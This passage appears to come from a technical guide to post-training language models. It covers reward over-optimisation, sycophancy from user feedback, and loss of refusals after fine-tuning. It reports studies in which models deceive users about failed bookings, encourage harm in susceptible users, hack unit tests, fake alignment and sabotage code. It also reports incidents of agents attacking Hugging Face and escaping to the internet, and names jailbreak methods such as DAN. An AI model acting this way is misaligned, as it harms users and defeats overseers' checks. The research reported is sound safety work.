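To find the peak, researchers have to measure true quality repeatedly during training, and human judgements are too expensive for that. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore used a reward model in place of human judges. They took InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" standard and used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They then trained smaller "proxy" reward models on these labels, optimised answers against a proxy with PPO or best-of-N sampling, and scored the results with the gold model.

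The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these formulas fit the gold score:

best-of-N: gold score = d (α − β d)

PPO: gold score = d (α − β log d)

The constant α reflects how quickly quality improves at first, and β reflects how strongly exploitation then reduces it. With α at 1 and β at 0.5 (invented values), the gold score under PPO is 1.0 at a KL divergence of 1, peaks at 1.36 at a divergence of 7.4, and falls to 0.98 at 25. By 55, it is back to zero, the starting model's score.

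The best-of-N formula, derived from data with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons both raised gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from the training than a smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

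In these experiments, the KL penalty kept the policy closer to the starting model but did not raise the gold score at any given distance from it. A developer could have achieved the same effect by stopping training earlier. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their settings.

### Why quality falls instead of levelling off

For quality to fall while the proxy score rises, the reward model's errors must favour the kinds of answers that training moves towards. Random errors would only make the improvement smaller. Suppose the proxy score is the true quality plus random noise, and the two vary equally. An answer that scores 2 points above average is then only 1 point better on average, because noise accounts for the other point. Training would raise quality by half as much as the score, but quality would still rise.

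*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that an equal error in every score does no harm either, because the ranking of the answers stays the same. The peak in quality is common, but the paper also cites an analysis in which quality can instead rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and later recover, depending on the conditions.

### Newer measurements

The same pattern appears when a judge model scores answers against a rubric, a written list of criteria. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with GRPO on medical and science questions, using GPT-4o mini to score the answers. Every 20 steps, they also tested the model on separate questions and had both GPT-4o mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, score its answers. The stronger judge was too expensive to score every training answer because it cost 20 times as much.

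On the medical test, the stronger judge's score for the 8-billion-parameter model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from GPT-4o mini kept rising, to 72%. On the science test, the stronger judge's score fell by more than 21 points from its peak within 600 steps.

If the stronger judge were only too strict, its scores would be lower throughout training, but they would not start to fall while the other judge's scores rose. The stronger judge could still have made more mistakes as the answers changed, so the team also examined the answers. Late in training, the answers had become more uniform and relied on templates. Many rubrics include a criterion such as "well-organized", so a model that opens every answer with a tidy list can earn credit under all of them, whatever the content.

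As a remedy, Yang and colleagues left out a random part of each rubric at every training step, so that no single criterion always earned a reward. All the answers to one prompt faced the same criteria, which kept GRPO's comparisons fair. The table gives the stronger judge's scores in percent:

| Model and test | Peak, full rubric | Steps 400–600, full rubric | Steps 400–600, about half the criteria left out |
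|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medical | 31.2 | 28.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B, science | 67.5 | 50.4 | 57.4 |
| 4B, medical | 27.9 | 23.2 | 26.2 |
| 4B, science | 63.2 | 41.6 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, medical | 19.8 | 16.3 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B, science | 50.3 | 34.4 | 37.8 |

The remedy slowed the decline in most cases but did not stop it. Ending the 8B science run at its peak would have produced a much better model than either version at step 600, but the developer would need the expensive judge to tell when the peak had passed.

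Quality can also fall almost from the start. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a small study of GRPO on a legal task, the reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 between steps 15 and 45, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. On a larger set of 320 questions, the trained model was 43 percentage points less accurate than the starting model. Its answers were also 86 words longer on average, with more citations and legal jargon.

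Best-of-N sampling has this problem even with recent reward models. *APLOT* (2025) repeated the gold-score test with proxy reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B and a 27-billion-parameter gold model. When Qwen 2.5 7B wrote the answers, the gold scores for several proxies levelled off or fell once the KL divergence passed 2, a level reached by sampling only about 19 answers per prompt. With the paper's own method of training a reward model, the gold scores did not decline over the range tested.

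A reward model's accuracy before policy training may not predict how reliable it will be during that training. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), reward models that reason before scoring do better than others on validation tests, but this advantage shrinks and often reverses once a policy trains against them.

### Over-optimisation without a reward model

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it produces a similar curve. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO, IPO and SLiC (a related loss that stops widening the gap between two answers once it reaches a set target), with seven values of β for each. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with those in the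 dataset.

Win rates rose and then fell as the models moved away from the reference model. When β allowed a lot of movement, most 6.9B runs peaked within the first quarter of a single pass through the data. Gao and colleagues' formula for PPO fitted these win rates well. The smallest model deteriorated soonest. IPO was less prone to this decline than DPO, as its limit on the gap would suggest, and showed little or none with the largest model.

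For DPO and SLiC, the training loss and the share of pairs that the model ranked correctly were only weakly related to the win rate, so these usual statistics did not signal its decline. Penalizing long answers changed the trade-off, but the win rate still peaked and then fell, so the models were exploiting more than length.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to the fact that these losses do not constrain answers outside the data, the same weakness seen earlier with the fake phone script. In a toy problem with a single pair, all three losses moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

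In the Reddit experiments, win rates improved at first as the preferred answers became less likely (likelihood displacement), and declined only after further displacement.

Online training also over-optimises, but it may lose less quality than offline training. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) cites experiments in which offline methods deteriorated more than online ones and, like Song and colleagues, suggests that the cause is poor control of the KL divergence.

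### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The flattery described at the start, when GPT-4o encouraged a user who felt like a god and a prophet, came from an update that had looked like an improvement. OpenAI trains its chat models by reinforcement learning with several reward signals, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that ChatGPT users give to answers, and it changed how the model used memory and fresher data.

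Each change to GPT‑4o had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users also tend to favor responses that agree with them. OpenAI's first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes the mistake more simply as giving too much weight to short-term feedback.

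Before the release, the automated tests generally looked good, and most of the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and OpenAI had no release test for it. The safety tests that could block a release focused on harm by malicious users. OpenAI chose to rely on the positive results and released the update.

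The trial with users was also a weak check on this change. OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among the measures it uses in such trials. A model that had learned to earn more approval would do well on those ratings whether it had become more useful or just more flattering.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI has since promised to treat problems such as sycophancy and deception as reasons to block a release, even when user trials look good.

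OpenAI called this explanation an early assessment. It published no comparison of models trained with and without the new signal, so the episode does not show how much of the sycophancy came from users' ratings.

### Training on heart reactions at Meta

Meta ran such a comparison with a different signal, the heart-shaped "Love" reaction that users of the Meta AI chatbot can add to an answer. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which answers would receive this reaction. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that differed only in how much weight they gave this prediction alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety.

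| Weight on the heart reward | Change in heart reactions from real users |
|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline |
| 0.1 | +9.7% |
| 0.3 | +28% |

The version with the highest weight on the heart reward lost the most helpfulness. Both versions trained for hearts also scored lower on safety than the baseline, by similar amounts, and their tone became noticeably more cheerful. Users often add a heart to end a conversation warmly, and the model learned to add needless goodbyes such as "Bye! Sending Love!" when the reward had too much weight.

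About 0.1% of answers received a heart, and the team counted every other answer in the data as a negative example, whether the user disliked it or did not react. Users rarely give a heart to a refusal, so the reward model sometimes penalised correct refusals. For the bank request, the heart reward could therefore favour a friendly reply that helps the fraudster. Filtering the data with a safety classifier helped only slightly, and the team relied on the separate safety reward instead.

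The reward model had seemed trustworthy because, across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in real heart reactions. But none of those versions had been trained directly to get hearts, so the test could not show how a model might exploit the score.

### Manipulation of the most susceptible users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used simulated users to test whether user feedback could teach a model something worse than flattery. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already gone through safety training. In each round, the model talked to the simulated users, another language model supplied their thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the researchers trained the model on those labels with KTO. The new model then wrote the answers for the next round,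 so the training was closer to semi-online than to ordinary offline KTO.

The team designed four settings in which users might reward bad behaviour:

| Setting | Why the feedback misleads | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chats | Users want approval for a harmful habit | To encourage violence, theft or drug use |
| Bookings | Users cannot see that the booking tool failed | To claim success, or to talk users out of the trip |
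| Advice on a risky choice | The choice brings short-term enjoyment | To leave out the negative consequences |
| Political questions | Users like agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, even though the starting model rarely showed it in most of these settings. It also appeared in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. A different training method gave similar results in early tests, so KTO's loss was probably not the cause.

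In the therapy setting, the researchers then made only some users susceptible. The model could see a short description of each user, which might suggest that the person was easily convinced. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else suitable advice. This earns more reward than treating all users alike, because the other 98% would give harmful advice a thumbs-down.

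Such behaviour is hard to find with random checks. If 2% of users are susceptible and the model harms all of them and nobody else, a random sample of 100 conversations has a 13% chance of containing no harmful ones. Public tests may never include the cues that trigger the behaviour. On standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored about the same as the original model.

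### Attempts to prevent the manipulation

Williams and colleagues first mixed ordinary safety data into every round. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up three-quarters of the training data, but it improved the models' scores on the standard tests, which would have made them look safer than they were.

Next, GPT-4o mini removed the conversations it classified as harmful before training. This worked better, but no version of the filter was reliable. In the therapy and political settings, the filter detected most harmful answers, yet the model still learned harmful behaviour from the remaining borderline cases. In the booking setting, the model stopped lying about failed bookings and instead began to steer users away from booking, which was harder for the filter to detect.

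When the researchers let the trained model reason before answering, its reasoning nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, even though the training had not included any reasoning. A developer who read only these justifications could think the advice was well meant.

The main weakness of this evidence is that the users were simulated. The team chose settings in which harmful answers would earn approval, and it describes one of them, the advice on risky choices, as unrealistic. The experiments show what a model can learn if a few users reward harm, but they don't measure how many real users do.

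### From hacked tests to broader misbehaviour

Program-based scorers avoid the problem of models learning to please people, but models can exploit them too. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (November 2025) examined what else a model learns when it does this. They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, either in additional training documents or in the prompt. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on real coding tasks from Anthropic's own training, choosing ones where cheating was possible. One cheat makes a program exit early with a code that means success, so that the tests appear to pass.

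The model learned to cheat on unit tests, and its behaviour also worsened on unrelated evaluations. It pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about harmful goals. When it worked as a coding agent on the researchers' own project, it sometimes tried to sabotage the code.

After ordinary safety training, with RLHF on chat-style prompts, the model behaved well in tests that resembled a chat but remained misaligned on tasks where it acted as an agent. Testing only conversations would have missed the remaining misalignment.

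Three measures did help: preventing the cheating, using more varied prompts in the safety training, and inoculation prompting. Inoculation prompting means telling the model in the training prompt that exploiting the tests is acceptable in this case. The model still learns to cheat, but the cheating no longer leads to other kinds of bad behaviour, perhaps because the model does not learn to treat it as wrong.

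The researchers gave the model knowledge of how to cheat and chose tasks where cheating would work, so the study does not show how often this happens in normal development. But it suggests that an exploitable verifier can cause harm beyond wrong answers to programming problems.

### How fixed pairs, user labels and live scoring fail

| Feedback | Main weakness | Why the developer may miss it |
|---|---|---|
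| Fixed pairs | No information about answers outside the dataset | The loss and the margin keep improving |
| Labels from users | Users reward what pleases them at the time | Users like the model, and the harm may reach only a few of them |
| Live scoring | The policy finds answers that the scorer overrates | The faulty scorer also measures progress |

With fixed pairs, people finish comparing the answers before training begins, so the model cannot influence their judgments or be rewarded for a new trick it discovers. The danger is that it drifts toward answers that nobody compared. Stopping training early is an easy remedy if the developer tests intermediate versions of the model.

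Training on user ratings can teach a model to adapt its tricks to each user, because the user's messages reveal something about them. Paid annotation mostly avoids this problem, since the model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer and can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. If the developer retrains on each new round of user ratings, any influence the model has over its users also shapes the next round of data.

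Live scoring rates the policy's current answers, so it can correct mistakes in them, but it can also reinforce a successful trick at the next update. Zhang and colleagues suspected this had happened when online DPO brought little improvement on their Danish tests. Developers can slow over-optimisation by retraining the reward model on fresh human judgements, although *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* reports that each round of retraining helps less than the last.

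No experiment has compared all three kinds of feedback on the same model and task, so it is unclear which fails soonest.

### Models that act while they are still in training

In ordinary online training, the policy's answers go only to a scorer, so a dangerous answer does no direct harm. But a policy that is learning to use tools, such as running programs or using the internet, takes real actions during each attempt, before it is scored. A low score can make a harmful action less likely in future, but can't undo the one already taken.

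Reinforcement learning also requires the model to try different actions over many attempts. Zhou and colleagues' web-search agent made 51,200 attempts in 50 training steps, enough for an action that occurs once in 10,000 attempts to happen about five times. The model may also take these actions before its main safety training, if that comes in a later stage. Offline training instead updates the model on recorded actions. Recording them still requires running a model, but that can be an older one whose behaviour the developer knows better.

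In August 2026, OpenAI slowed its training partly for this reason. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. The company was responding to the July incident in which its agents attacked Hugging Face, and to early signs that a coming model might have dangerous hacking abilities. It used the pause to isolate its training systems better and extend its monitoring. It kept its largest planned run on hold longer, until 28 August.

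A second pause followed in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the pause lasted 11 days. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI resumed training its most capable models on 1 October, with tighter security and no internet access.

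These precautions increase the computation needed for online training and can interrupt it. OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning with tools for its more capable models, and estimates that this adds roughly 20% to the computation used to generate the monitored output. If the system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the run unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

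## Which methods preserve earlier safety training?

A model that refuses the bank request may stop refusing it after further training on harmless data. Developers often adapt a finished chat model to a narrower job, such as mathematics or legal questions. Every example in the training data for that job shows the model doing what the user asked, and no term in the loss preserves refusals. Because the same weights produce the mathematics and the refusals, an update that improves the mathematics can weaken the refusals.

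### Six objectives on the same tasks

In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tested whether the choice of loss affects this damage. They mainly used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which already refuses many harmful requests. They trained it separately on school mathematics (GSM8K), engineering questions (SuperGPQA), legal reasoning and cybersecurity, with budgets from 25,000 to 800,000 tokens.

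Three of the six objectives were SFT, DPO and ORPO. The fourth added a KL penalty to the ordinary task loss. The fifth, conditional fine-tuning, puts a "safe" or "unsafe" marker before each prompt, so that developers can later use the "safe" marker to request safe behaviour. The sixth was inoculation prompting, which Anthropic used against reward hacking. Here, half of the training prompts also told the model to do something undesirable, such as commit a logical fallacy.

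Vennemeyer and colleagues sent each trained model harmful requests in five disguises, including role-play, translation into Zulu and a prompt called DAN ("do anything now"), which asks the model to play a character without rules. They found that attack success hardly differed between training objectives at up to 50,000 training tokens. From 200,000 tokens, it rose fastest with SFT and DPO and was lowest with ORPO.

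Their own averages only partly support this. The table gives attack success in percent, averaged over all budgets and attacks, with 95% margins of error:

| Objective | Mathematics | Engineering | Legal | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 8.5 ± 1.2 | 11.9 ± 1.8 | 12.3 ± 1.9 | 12.4 ± 1.7 |
| DPO | 9.1 ± 1.3 | 10.9 ± 1.7 | 12.3 ± 1.8 | 11.6 ± 1.7 |
| ORPO | 6.8 ± 1.0 | 11.5 ± 1.7 | 11.9 ± 1.8 | 11.5 ± 1.7 |
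| KL penalty | 11.5 ± 1.6 | 11.0 ± 1.7 | 12.0 ± 1.8 | 11.7 ± 1.7 |
| Conditional fine-tuning | 9.5 ± 1.4 | 10.8 ± 1.7 | 12.3 ± 1.8 | 11.8 ± 1.8 |
| Inoculation prompting | 10.1 ± 1.4 | 12.4 ± 1.8 | 11.8 ± 1.7 | 11.2 ± 1.7 |

ORPO has the lowest average on mathematics, but SFT has the second lowest and the KL penalty the highest. On the other three datasets, the best and worst objectives differ by less than the margin of error on any single result.

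Averaging over budgets does not explain the KL result, though it can hide a difference that appears only at the largest budgets. If all the models began equally resistant and those trained with the KL penalty then lost resistance more slowly, their average should be lower than SFT's, but it is 3 points higher. Vennemeyer and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy.

On mathematics, ORPO had a slightly lower attack success rate than inoculation prompting but solved fewer problems. At 800,000 tokens, the ORPO model had an attack success rate of 8.7% and solved 60.0% of the problems, compared with 9.3% and 73.5% for inoculation prompting. Vennemeyer and colleagues recommend inoculation prompting as a practical default because it needs no new data and reduces accuracy only a little.

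### What else differed between the runs

The six runs differed in their data as well as their losses. The rejected answers for DPO and ORPO included unsafe ones, so these runs received safety training that the SFT runs did not. The unsafe answers may explain ORPO's lead over SFT, but they cannot be sufficient by themselves, since DPO had them too and did no better than SFT on mathematics.

Another problem with the DPO comparison is that the loss printed in the paper leaves out the reference model that standard DPO uses. If the training code follows the printed formula, the results provide little evidence about standard DPO.

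The test of the KL penalty was also weak. The penalty's weight was 0.001, so a divergence of 10 would add only 0.01 to the loss. A stronger penalty might preserve more safety, but the model would probably learn the new task less well.

Even the longest run was small, since Tülu 3's demonstrations contain more than 600 times as many tokens. Vennemeyer and colleagues also trained only small LoRA matrices, and they warn that full training may behave differently. They repeated the GSM8K experiment with four more models from the Gemma and Qwen families. At 25,000 tokens, results depended mostly on the model, and the objective began to matter more only at 400,000.

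### Changes in personality

Jailbreak tests can miss other side effects of training. Vennemeyer and colleagues also gave the models questions that measure the "Dark Triad" of Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy, and recorded how likely each model was to choose the answer that fits the trait being tested.

Training on correct mathematics raised these scores, mostly at 400,000 tokens or more. SFT raised them the most, and inoculation prompting raised them almost as much, although it had kept attack success fairly low at the largest budget. With ORPO and the KL penalty, the scores did not change significantly at any budget. Scores on tests of truthfulness, toxicity and gender bias stayed fairly stable with most objectives, so the change seems to have been narrow. A questionnaire of this kind doesn't show whether the model would act differently towards users.

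### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

The losses in that study all use answers that existed before training. Online training may preserve more of a model's existing abilities. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared SFT with GRPO on the same prompts, starting from Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct. They trained dozens of models on mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use, then measured forgetting on six unrelated tests of knowledge, common sense, truthfulness, instruction-following and programming.

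As GRPO models improved at the new task, their scores on the old tests barely changed. SFT models that reached similar skill at the new task lost much more of their earlier ability. The difference was greatest in mathematics, where even small gains from SFT came with large losses elsewhere.

GRPO had no KL penalty in these runs, and Shenfeld and colleagues argue that the models stayed close to their starting point because they trained on their own answers. For example, a model might solve an equation correctly in a short form 30% of the time and in a long form 1% of the time, and get it wrong otherwise. If online training removes the wrong answers and keeps the balance between the two correct forms, the model will use the short form about 97% of the time, and its KL divergence from the starting model will be 1.17. SFT on correct long-form demonstrations also removes the wrong answers, but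 it pushes the model towards always using the long form, which gives a divergence of 4.61.

To test whether this movement causes forgetting, the team built a small image classifier to identify handwritten digits as odd or even. Any digit of the same parity counted as a correct answer, so many different sets of labels were equally correct. For both SFT and reinforcement learning, the KL divergence on this new task accounted for 96% of the variation in how much the classifier forgot an older task, recognising clothes. In the language models, the figure was 71%.

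SFT did even better than reinforcement learning when it used the correct labels closest to the classifier's existing outputs. In another test, SFT on answers from a model trained by reinforcement learning caused no more forgetting than reinforcement learning itself. A developer may therefore be able to get much of the benefit of reinforcement learning from SFT by choosing demonstrations that the model could plausibly have written.

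Negative examples are another possible explanation, because reinforcement learning lowers the probability of wrong answers and SFT does not. Shenfeld and colleagues compared methods with and without such examples. Both online methods, including a simple one that reinforces correct answers and ignores wrong ones, stayed closer to the starting model than the offline methods did.

The difficulty of the training examples may matter too. A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a problem it always gets wrong, while SFT trains on that problem like any other. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (Lu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of difficulty in models that process images. SFT on only the hardest photographs lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on unfamiliar artistic images by 14 points, while SFT on photographs of medium difficulty raised it by 1 point. SFT beat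 GRPO on unfamiliar images when the hardest examples were removed.

### Does this protect refusals?

None of those tests included harmful requests. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to 1,418 harmful requests from five datasets before and after reinforcement learning with a verifier for mathematics or code. The share of harmful answers fell by an average of 3.2 percentage points after this training, but rose by an average of 24.8 points in two models trained with SFT on mathematical reasoning.

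The average for reinforcement learning hides opposite results. The table combines the five datasets, counting every request equally:

| Starting model | Training | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | REINFORCE++, mathematics | 59.8% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GRPO, mathematics | 59.8% | 51.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GRPO, mathematics | 26.0% | 28.6% |
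| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | GRPO, code | 14.5% | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | GRPO, mathematics | 14.5% | 16.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | GRPO, mathematics | 9.8% | 13.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (OpenThinker) | 9.8% | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (s1.1) | 9.8% | 44.1% |

The whole improvement comes from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which answered most harmful requests to begin with. The three runs that started from Instruct models, which were initially the safest, all ended slightly less safe. The decline was clearest in the 32-billion-parameter model. On BeaverTails, the largest dataset, the share of its answers that were harmful rose from 9.9% to 15.7%.

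Reinforcement learning still did far less damage than SFT to the same 32B model. The comparison was not controlled, because other groups had trained the two SFT models on their own data. Those models learned from demonstrations with long written-out reasoning, while reinforcement learning needed only problems and final answers. The gap could come from the demonstrations as much as from the training method.

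Cho and colleagues also prove that training leaves safety unchanged if reward and safety are unrelated across a model's possible answers to a prompt. A reward for correct mathematics seems to meet this condition, since it does not apply to the bank request. But the proof treats each prompt separately and assumes that training finds the best policy for each. In a real network, training on equations also changes the answers to other prompts, and a KL penalty measured on equations does not directly limit those changes.

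### The last data seen in pretraining

The damage can also depend on how the model was trained before post-training. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) trained six copies of a partly pretrained 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on another 500 million tokens each, about 1% of what the model had already been trained on. One copy received ordinary web text, and another received safety text containing harmful scenarios, unsafe drafts and critiques of those drafts. The other four received filtered web text, discussions of values and AI conduct, mathematics or synthetic educational text.

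All six then went through the same SFT, which included some safety examples, and the same DPO on 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs. After SFT, the copies with web text and safety text both refused between 88% and 90% of harmful requests. DPO then removed refusals from both, but by different amounts. The table shows the loss in percentage points, averaged over three runs:

| Harmful requests | Web text last | Safety text last |
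|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| BeaverTails | 33.0 | 27.8 |
| XSTest | 51.9 | 35.7 |
| Average | 32.2 | 24.0 |

UltraFeedback mostly ranks answers by general quality, so these losses resemble the fall in Tülu 3's safety scores after DPO. More unusually, two models with nearly equal scores before DPO had different scores after it. A developer who tests a model only after SFT would not anticipate this difference.

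Safety training survived DPO better when the safety text came last. A model trained on filtered web text and then safety text lost about 21 points of refusal on average after DPO, while a model trained on the same text in the opposite order lost about 36. Explicit refusals in the text did not cause the protection, because the discussions of values contained more of them and gave no consistent protection.

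The team repeated the main comparison on Pythia-1B. Before DPO, the version that saw safety text last refused less often than the other version (79.6% against 84.3%), but after DPO it refused more often (69.1% against 59.0%). Because the two versions already differed before DPO, this test is less clean than the one on OLMo 2.

Reinforcement learning also made these small models refuse less often. Lu and colleagues used GRPO, with a verifier and a KL penalty, to train the two main OLMo 2 copies to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The copies learned the task equally well, but refusal fell by 16.9 points in the one with web text and 6.1 points in the one with safety text. With a second arithmetic task, it fell by 18.2 and 10.5 points, respectively.

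This is the strongest evidence here against assuming that reinforcement learning leaves refusals intact. The losses may have been large because the models had so much to learn, since they solved almost none of the divisor problems at first and about 59% by the end. A model has to move further from its starting point to learn something it almost never does, and in the experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues, models that moved further forgot more. Nobody tested this explanation on the OLMo 2 copies.

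The protection from safety text has drawbacks and limits. The copy that received this text also refused more harmless requests and scored about 0.9 points lower on general tests. When a classifier scored how harmful the answers were, not just whether the model refused, the two copies differed only weakly, if at all.

The effect also shrank as pretraining went on. The same 500 million tokens of safety text preserved 9.1 points of refusal when the model had seen 49 billion tokens, 3.0 points at 504 billion and about 0.5 points at 4 trillion. Keeping the safety text at 1% of pretraining would take 40 billion tokens at 4 trillion, and the team did not try this.

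### Restoring lost safety

A developer can train a model for safety again after it has stopped refusing unsafe requests. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared DPO, ORPO and four forms of SFT for this purpose in *The Art of (Mis)alignment*. They used versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B whose safety training they had deliberately weakened. They tested the models on 1,900 unsafe questions and used a majority vote of three language models to decide whether each answer was safe.

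DPO generally restored the most safety, except in Llama models that the team had weakened by SFT with LoRA or its memory-saving variant, QLoRA. Zhang and colleagues suggest that DPO works well here because safety datasets contain many kinds of acceptable answers. Comparing a safer answer with a less safe one may then teach a model more than copying the wording of either. This could also explain why ORPO, which did well when Nguyen and colleagues taught refusals to pretrained models, was less effective at restoring refusals.

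DPO also reduced usefulness more than the other methods did. Llama's average score on tests of knowledge, mathematics, reading and common sense fell notably, while Gemma's stayed about the same. The team considered online reinforcement learning too expensive to include, so the comparison does not show whether that method, which seems to cause less forgetting, would also restore safety with less loss of usefulness.
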